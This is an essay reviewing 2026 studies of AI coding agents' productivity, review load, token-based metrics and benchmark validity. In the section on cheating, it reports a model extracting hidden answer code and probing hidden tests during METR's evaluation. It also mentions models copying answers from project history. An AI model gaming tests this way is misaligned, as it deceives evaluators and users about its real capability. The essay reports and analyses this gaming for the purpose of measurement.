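*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the AI tools and put no limit on tokens. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

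The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31. The company therefore met its target about ten months after announcing it.

Little changed when the target was announced. Output rose when individual developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. To separate this rise from other changes, He and colleagues compared how each developer's monthly count changed after they first used AI with how it changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. In their main estimate, a developer with the usage typical of April 2026 opened 1.46 times as many pull requests. Starting to use AI accounts for a rise of about 12%, and the rest is associated with accumulated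 use. The gap between 1.46 and 2.09 reflects changes that affected the whole company at once.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so the gain may appear to grow with AI use partly because higher output leads to more use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and either could be due to chance. But of the 113 developers in the comparison group whose tool logs showed no AI use, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. Unrecorded AI use in that group would make the measured gain too small.

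He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company they studied had unusually good conditions, with unlimited tool budgets, enthusiastic management and many new projects. Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. A bank with a 20-year-old core system therefore has little reason to expect its output to double.

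#### Did developers game the target?

He and his colleagues found few signs that developers had met the target by splitting their work into more pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance.

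The growth in size is weaker evidence than it looks. The increase from 35 to 61 lines is a factor of about 1.7, and Kwa's estimates from METR's early-2025 trial suggest that AI could pad a pull request by that much. Developers could therefore have split their work and still submitted longer pull requests. The unchanged number of files and commits per pull request is stronger evidence, since splitting would normally reduce both. He and colleagues conclude that the checks are evidence against gaming but do not show the value of the added code. They had no release records, and in public projects the gains shrink further before a release.

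#### What the extra pull requests cost

Claude Code tokens cost the company $42 per developer in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, about 20 times as much. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.7 times their earlier level over the same period, so the token cost of each pull request rose about twelvefold.

Part of the twentyfold rise probably comes from a switch between products. The $42 excludes Cursor, which the company offered until February 2026, because the researchers could not express its cost in dollars. The rise also started from a very low level. On these figures, the company spent about $19 on tokens per pull request in April 2026. Even if tokens caused the whole increase in pull requests since July, each additional one cost about $45, not counting the time of the people who wrote and reviewed it. That is cheap if the change saves an engineer an hour of work, but the money is wasted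 if nobody needed the change.

### Review under a growing load

The company as a whole handled 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by using AI tools for more of the reviewing. These tools reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the rise and 84% at the end. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

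The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests that the company handled in early 2025. The figures are approximate.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so they were still reviewing carefully. But about nine times as many pull requests went without human review in April 2026 as in early 2025.

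A manager tracking how long changes took would have had trouble seeing this. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure fell in early 2026 because more pull requests were merged without comments from a person, not because reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests that a person had commented on, the equivalent figure was 63 hours before the volume rose, peaked near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

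#### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence of quality

If careless review had let in a lot of broken code, one would expect more reverts, which undo earlier changes, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. Developers also seem to have been busier in general after merging AI-authored work, not just busier repairing it. In the week after merging it, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other work, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature.

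He and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the data don't support much more. The share of reverts can stay flat while their number grows, and at the April 2026 level of AI use, developers made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before. A revert also depends on somebody noticing the fault, and people were now reviewing a smaller share of the changes. A team that can get a repair from an agent in minutes also has less reason to undo the original change, so the fault would appear in the records as a bug fix. Bug fixes grew faster than any other type of pull request at this company, but the researchers didn't have its issue tracker and couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. Code that works but is hard to follow may cause no reverts.

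The merge rate is even less informative. It fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. But people reviewed nearly nine in ten pull requests before the rise and only about two in three after it, so the two merge rates reflect different levels of human review.

### Microsoft's command-line agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers run from a text terminal. They took engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5, 2026 and estimated how many pull requests this group would have merged without the tools. They fitted a statistical model to data from the 15 months before the rollout, relating the group's daily output to that of engineers who never used the tools, and used it to project the group's output to the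 end of April. The group merged 24% more pull requests than projected, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. As a check, the researchers ran the model as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and correctly found no clear effect. This check can't rule out that the early adopters happened to have a lot of work ready to merge in January.

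Microsoft's 24% is not directly comparable with the 46% at the unnamed company. Microsoft's engineers had already used other forms of Copilot for several years, so the 24% is the gain from adding new AI tools to old ones. The unnamed company's baseline is the period before a developer's first recorded use of either of its main AI tools.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. Some of the difference probably isn't due to AI, since an engineer who spends most of a week at a conference will use the tools less and merge less.

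By a similar comparison, merged pull requests rose 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks with Claude Code. This surprised the researchers, because public comparisons at the time generally favoured Claude Code. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's way of working better. A count of pull requests can't show whether a tool is better or people just use it for smaller jobs.

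### Do more tokens mean more work?

Tokens are even easier to count than pull requests. To test whether token counts measure work, Agarwal and colleagues linked five weeks of coding-agent use at JetBrains, from late June to early August 2026, to each engineer's commits.

Comparing different engineers can be misleading. Suppose Ana uses 10 million tokens a week and makes 5 commits, while Ben uses 100 million and makes 15. Ben may get more done because of his agents, or his job may simply involve more coding. The researchers therefore also compared each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks. Ana's role and habits are much the same from one week to the next, so they can't explain why she made more commits in a week when she used more tokens. The model is

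$$E[\text{tokens}_{it}] = \exp\left(c_i + d \log(\text{commits}_{it}) + t_t\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the usual level of engineer $i$ and $t_t$ captures anything that affected everyone in week $t$, such as a new AI model. The number of interest is $d$. If tokens rose in proportion to commits, $d$ would be 1, and a week with twice the commits would use twice the tokens. The estimate was 0.26, so a week with twice the commits used only about 20% more tokens. In the other direction, a week with twice the usual tokens had about 10% more commits, with an interval of roughly 2% to 25%.

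Token use also varied widely between weeks with similar numbers of commits. When the researchers sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits, a week at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th percentile, depending on the group. A delay between using an agent and committing the result doesn't explain this, because the link between token use and commits was strongest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days.

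How agents work explains some of the spread. At each step, the software sends the model the conversation so far, including what the agent has read. In the median call, it sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. A long session therefore gets expensive whether or not it is going well. The choice of model matters too. At the same number of commits, a week spent entirely on a newly released model used about 45% more tokens than a week without it.

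#### A problem for commits as well

The weak link between tokens and commits is evidence against both measures, because if each closely tracked the amount of work, they would also track each other.

A rough calculation shows how serious the problem is. For straight-line fits, multiplying the slopes in the two directions gives the square of the correlation. Here the slopes are 0.26 and 0.13, which suggests a correlation of about 0.18. They come from a different kind of model, so this is only a guide. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

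$$r_{\text{tokens, commits}} = r_{\text{tokens, work}} \times r_{\text{commits, work}}$$

At least one of the measures must then correlate with work at about 0.43 (the square root of 0.18) or less. For example, if commits correlate with work at 0.6, tokens correlate with it at only 0.3. We can't tell from this calculation which measure is worse. The errors in the two measures may also be related, since a week of research uses many tokens and produces few commits. If so, both measures could be better than the calculation suggests.

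JetBrains' survey indicates that such work is common. In 89% of technical staff's evaluations of a coding agent, the respondent had used it that week for something other than coding, such as analyzing data, brainstorming or research, while 63% mentioned coding. People who had used the agent only for coding reported saving a median of three hours that week, compared with a median of ten for those with two or more other uses. These self-reports have the weaknesses that METR's trials exposed, but they suggest that counting commits misses much of what people find useful about agents.

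Some of the tokens were wasted. Of the substantive survey answers about lost time, 49% described wrong or low-quality output. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two-fifths of token use did not vary with the number of commits. That share could include both a prototype that settles a design and an afternoon of failed attempts, and there is no way to distinguish between them from a token count.

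JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been product testing, and five weeks is a short period. But the company had set no target for token use, so employees competing to use the most tokens can't explain why the link was weak.

#### Vendor figures, and cost per pull request

Companies that sell engineering analytics have published comparisons of spending and output. Nobody has peer-reviewed these figures, and the companies only partly disclose their methods. Agarwal and colleagues put several results on a common scale by calculating how much more output goes with a tenfold increase in spending.

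| Source | Kind of evidence | Output with ten times the spend |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, same engineer in different weeks | Research | 35% more commits |
| Agarwal and colleagues, different engineers | Research | 30% more commits |
| He and colleagues, one company over time | Research | At most 76% more pull requests |
| Jellyfish, light users compared with heavy users | Vendor analytics | About 40% more pull requests |
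| Press summary of vendor data | Vendor analytics | About twice as many merged pull requests |

The 76% figure compares the growth in pull requests since early 2025 with the growth in spending since July. Measuring both over the same months gives about 50%. None of these figures shows what would happen if a company told its engineers to spend more, because the engineers chose how much to use the tools.

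Some vendors also divide token cost by merged pull requests and present the result as a return on investment. Such ratios can make an engineer look more efficient simply for having a busy week. In the JetBrains data, a week with twice the commits uses only 1.2 times the tokens, so its tokens per commit are 40% lower. Any agent work that ends without a commit also counts as a pure loss.

### Ranking staff by tokens

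Several companies began to treat heavy token use as a sign of a good employee, and maximizing it became known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered the token use of more than 85,000 staff and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in the Fortune article *A Meta employee created a dashboard* that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leaderboard closed two days after the news site The Information wrote about it. Meta said it had not asked the employee to take it down. The company reportedly also had an official dashboard for software engineers.

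Some executives encouraged heavy spending on tokens. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to produce tokens, so he has a financial interest in engineers using more of them. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of their own salary on tokens and is five to ten times as productive. Even if he is right about that engineer, an average one might not gain as much from spending the same amount.

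Uber ranked teams by their use of AI tools and reportedly spent its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, confirmed the overspending to The Information, as Bratton reported in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect the rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers: "That link is not there yet." The overspending shows that Uber underestimated how much its engineers would use the tools, but they may not have wasted the money. Macdonald acknowledged that Uber might be shipping more.

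Uber later capped spending at $1,500 a month per tool. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calculates that an engineer using two tools could spend up to about 11% of median pay, far below Huang's 50%. Fortune (2026) reported that by August, Uber had also reduced what it paid per token.

The evidence about Salesforce is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues state that it set minimum monthly spending targets, citing The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. No established news outlet appears to have confirmed the targets. But Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reports that the company tells its customers to count the work agents do instead of tokens. A Salesforce executive said he could run up tokens with "endless loops" that led to nothing. Salesforce sells the agents whose work it proposes to count, so its proposed measure is also vendor analytics.

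#### How much gaming was there?

The reports of employees inflating their token counts are plausible but anecdotal. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) relies on employees who said colleagues were using an internal AI tool to automate unnecessary tasks. Munis writes that some employees had agents run for hours to raise their usage, but doesn't say how many did. Neither report includes usage logs that would show how common this was.

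Amazon had told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers watched it anyway, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The company closed its leaderboard on May 29 and replaced it with a measure of AI-assisted code that ships, the Miami Herald reports. Shipped code is closer to what users receive, but Goodhart's law would apply to this measure too if Amazon ranked people by it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* reports that Microsoft has since limited engineers' AI spending and told them that maximizing use is not the goal.

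### Volume as a warning light

One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed compared a line count to a canary in a coal mine. In *Lines-of-code considered helpful*, a startup founder who blogs as legostormtroopr compares it to a patient's temperature. Nurses take a temperature because it is quick and an unusual reading is a reason to investigate, but cooling the patient doesn't cure an infection. Similarly, a sharp fall in a team's line count may mean that its tasks have become harder, and a sharp rise may mean that nobody is reviewing the code properly. The founder opposes using lines as a target and calls tokenmaxxing a dumb metric.

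The post is an argument by analogy, without data, but the company that He and colleagues studied provides an example. Its pull requests were growing much faster than its pool of reviewers, so a manager who watched both counts could have predicted a shortage of reviewers. This holds whether or not the pull requests were valuable, because even a useless one takes up a reviewer's time. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. Depth matters because reviewers could meet a coverage target by approving everything without comment.

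Token counts can also show how widely a tool has spread, but the result depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a user. When the programmer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, the company replied that 40,000 of its staff used agents every week. Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day instead. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both sides could be right. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users consumed 79% of the tokens, so a company can have many weekly users but few heavy ones. The researchers suggest also reporting the share of engineers who use agents on most working days, because a new model that processes more text won't raise that share.

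Token spending is most reliable for planning budgets. Five-week totals ranked JetBrains engineers fairly consistently, so a team's past spending shows which members will probably need the most tokens. A single week is too noisy because engineers' rankings in any two weeks had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.6.

The worries at Amazon suggest that a promise not to judge anyone by these numbers may not prevent gaming. Publishing team totals instead of a ranking of named employees would probably help. Agarwal and colleagues propose that companies record which task each agent session served, so they can learn what the tokens achieved. A company could then trace the tokens used on a prototype to the decision it informed, even if the prototype never led to a commit.

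## Completed benchmark tasks and work that would be accepted

Engineers' work changes from month to month, so a company's records are a poor guide to whether a new model is better than the last one. A benchmark keeps the tasks fixed, but its score, usually the share of tasks completed, depends on what counts as completing one. Most coding benchmarks use automatic tests to decide. METR asked the people who run the software projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed such tests, and they would have rejected about half.

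### What the tests check

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, has 2,294 tasks. Each is a reported issue that an open-source project later fixed. Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to Epoch AI, testing software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The "Fail-to-Pass" tests failed before the project's own fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The "Pass-to-Pass" tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything. A patch completes the task if it passes both groups.

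Suppose the hotel-booking company from earlier has a price calculator that crashes when a booking has no check-out date. The issue asks for such bookings to be charged for one night. A model submits this:

```python
def price(booking):
    try:
        return rate * nights(booking)
    except Exception:
        return rate
```

The patched code charges for one night whenever anything goes wrong. It passes the hidden test, which checks that a booking without a check-out date is priced at one night. But an engineer who read the patch would reject it, because a guest who stays two weeks and whose check-out date has a typo would also be charged for one night, and nobody would see an error message.

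A correct patch can also fail the hidden test. For example, the company's engineer may have fixed the problem with a new function called `default_checkout`, which the test calls by name. That name wasn't in the issue, so a model that fixed the calculator another way would fail, even though guests would be charged correctly. Passing an incorrect patch is a false positive, and failing a correct one is a false negative. A benchmark can have many of both and still produce a believable score, because they partly cancel out.

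### Asking the maintainers

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), by Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR, measures the false positives. They recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

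The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them where each patch came from. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave the main reason. In the main analysis, METR counted any patch that had failed the automatic tests as one the maintainers would reject.

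Reviewers disagree about code, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and the maintainers accept 25% of all its patches, the gap is 35 percentage points. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to about 37% (25/0.68) and shrinks the gap to about 23 points.

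The actual results were close to this example. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Each of the three projects had a clear gap, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

The maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to something they could merge, so they were often asking for small changes. The 68% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the human patches were bad. To check whether the AI patches also failed over small problems, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way there. The models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

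#### Why they said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was poor code, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. They gave all three reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests, so style explains only part of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model in ways the automated score doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more accepted, but it still improved, because many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality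 than the Anthropic models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

#### What the study leaves open

The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose patch needs work gets comments and tries again. METR says explicitly that it is not claiming the agents couldn't have passed review with better prompts or some feedback. Evidence from real projects suggests that revision matters a lot. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, cites a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that projects merged most pull requests written with Claude Code, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them. Agents can therefore have a low acceptance rate on the first attempt and a high merge rate in practice. Neither the benchmark score nor the merge rate includes the hours people spend on revisions.

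The review was also somewhat artificial. The issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. Four people from three projects is also a small sample for generalizing about what professionals accept.

METR suggests that the gap between completed benchmark tasks and acceptable work makes the result of its early-2025 trial slightly less surprising. The best models of that time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, yet experienced developers took longer when they were allowed to use them. These two results are easier to reconcile if half of the "completed" tasks still needed work and the developers had to find out which half.

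### Is acceptance rising more slowly than the scores?

If the gap between the automated score and acceptance were constant, readers could correct for it by subtracting 24 points from the score. That correction wouldn't work if models were getting better at passing tests without getting better at writing acceptable code. METR found some evidence of this, which it calls weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could well be chance. When METR used only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

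The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further, concluding that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author left out one model at a time, predicted that model's acceptance rate from the others and measured the squared error. The error was 0.0100 for a flat line, 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line.

Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. The rising line typically misses by about 11 percentage points and the flat line by about 10, which is hardly a difference. Leaving out the first or last of the five models also forces the rising line to extrapolate, which penalizes it even if the trend is real. The flat line beats the step on the same test too, which would mean there was no improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large one. The test is too weak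 to detect changes of this size. The post does show that METR's acceptance data contain no good evidence of progress during 2025, which is a fair reply to anyone who cites the automated scores as proof of it.

#### Models from 2026

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, and METR's *Notes* series, where the study appeared, lists no repeat with later models. The closest substitute comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would require before merging a change. A patch scores zero if it misses any requirement classed as a "blocker". Meeting the other requirements adds to the score according to their weight. Tests check some requirements, and an AI model judges others, such as readability.

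In one task, the model had to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of that warning. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. The objection is sound, but in a real project it would probably have led to a one-line comment and a quick correction.

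Opus 4.8 had the best scores in June 2026, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Each set contains the smaller ones, so if the model ran with the same settings throughout, it scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. Depending on which of these scores readers see, they will think the model can barely write acceptable code or has nearly mastered the job.

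These scores also differ from the share of patches a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker but misses some minor points earns only partial credit, so the pass rate must be at least as high as the score. The scores can't be compared with METR's figures to measure progress, because the tasks and the standard differ. Cognition has an interest in a benchmark that buyers of coding agents will trust, and it keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't easily check the grading. It has also revised the benchmark since June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent that looks up a solution on the internet scores zero in version 1.1. The public leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

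### Errors in the tests themselves

METR's study is about patches that pass when they shouldn't, but tests can also fail correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

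The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for models, where one would expect more faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If no model could pass those 82 tasks without guessing or remembering what the tests check for, any score above about 84% would depend on doing so.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying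 the answers from the projects' saved history.

If the 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks that are broken were all impossible, no model could honestly score above 70%, yet scores have risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. Either some of the broken tasks can be passed, perhaps because their tests are too lenient, or the models got some answers from memory or from the project history. In both cases, part of that rise probably doesn't come from better programming. But the rise is much larger than the share of broken tasks, so it would be wrong to dismiss all of it.

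The audits also matter for METR's 24-point gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found wrongly rejected work in only one issue. OpenAI's results suggest that the true rate of wrongful rejections could be higher, though a faulty test doesn't mean that the model's patch was right. If the tests reject 40% of a model's patches and a tenth of those are acceptable, the adjusted acceptance rate rises by about 6 points, so most of the gap remains.

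### How the definition of success moves a time horizon

The figure that people quote most often for the progress of AI agents is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays people to do the tasks and times their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

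$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an employee's day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who knows the project. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

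#### Tests or maintainers

METR applied the same method to its merge study, once with the automatic tests and once with the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
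| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the choice of judge changes the estimated time horizon by a factor of six or seven. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a gap in percentage points becomes a much larger gap in minutes. These horizons are rough, since SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR trusts the difference in level but not the trend.

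#### Half the time or four times in five

Setting $p(t)$ to 0.8 in the formula and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly five hours when METR first published it, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An employer who can easily check the work and discard failures may care about the 50% horizon, but one who can't will care about the 80% horizon or one with an even higher success rate.

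Those two values imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, and extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of under ten seconds. That estimate isn't credible, because it lies far outside the data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, since it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Even the 80% figures are disputed. The post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are off by a factor of ten, and that four different models of progress fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

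A 50% horizon also doesn't show how predictable the failures are. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who learns which tasks are in which group can rely on the model much more than a 50% success rate suggests.

#### When the model cheats

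In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

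There are three obvious ways to score such attempts. The middle column below gives the success rate under each rule for a hypothetical model that solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on five. The last column gives METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
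| Leave those attempts out | 3 of 5, or 60% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10, or 80% | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is the natural rule for someone who wants to use the model's output, because a submission that fools the tests is worthless. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have solved the task if it had found no shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting these attempts as successes treats skill at breaking the test as skill at the job.

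METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Its tasks also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Smaller details of method also affect the estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The best models now complete most of the tasks, so the result depends on a few long ones and is more sensitive to such details than it used to be.

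#### Credit for part of a task

Some benchmarks give points for unfinished work. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's 72.6% score for *GPT-6 Astra* on this test includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean the model finished 72.6% of the tasks.

Giving partial credit can change a benchmark score substantially. Suppose every task has five steps and an agent completes only the first four each time. It scores 80% with partial credit and 0% without. An agent that finishes four tasks out of five and makes no progress on the fifth scores 80% under both rules. Partial credit is useful for comparing two models that rarely finish anything, and it is reasonable when a person can pick up where the agent stopped. But if an agent booking a flight stops before paying, partial credit counts the steps it completed even though the traveller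 has no ticket.

### When people judge professional work

Two benchmarks have people compare AI work with that of paid professionals instead of using automatic tests. In autumn 2025, GPT-5's success rate was 38.8% on one and 1.7% on the other.

The higher figure comes from *GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. They asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to supply tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or making a spreadsheet, together with the finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or they were about equal. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 led at first with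 47.6%, and by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. They took freelancers a mean of about 29 hours and a median of about 11.5. Reviewers compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned job. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Both sets of scores predate several generations of models, so they are useful for comparing the two tests but not for judging what AI can do now.

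Part of the difference comes from the kinds of work involved. Most GDPval tasks end in documents, slides or spreadsheets, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, so an agent has to use specialized software and check the result by eye or ear. The projects are also longer, and the client needs every part to work. An agent that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would deliver a five-part project without errors about 59% of the time, but a 30-part project only about 4% of the time.

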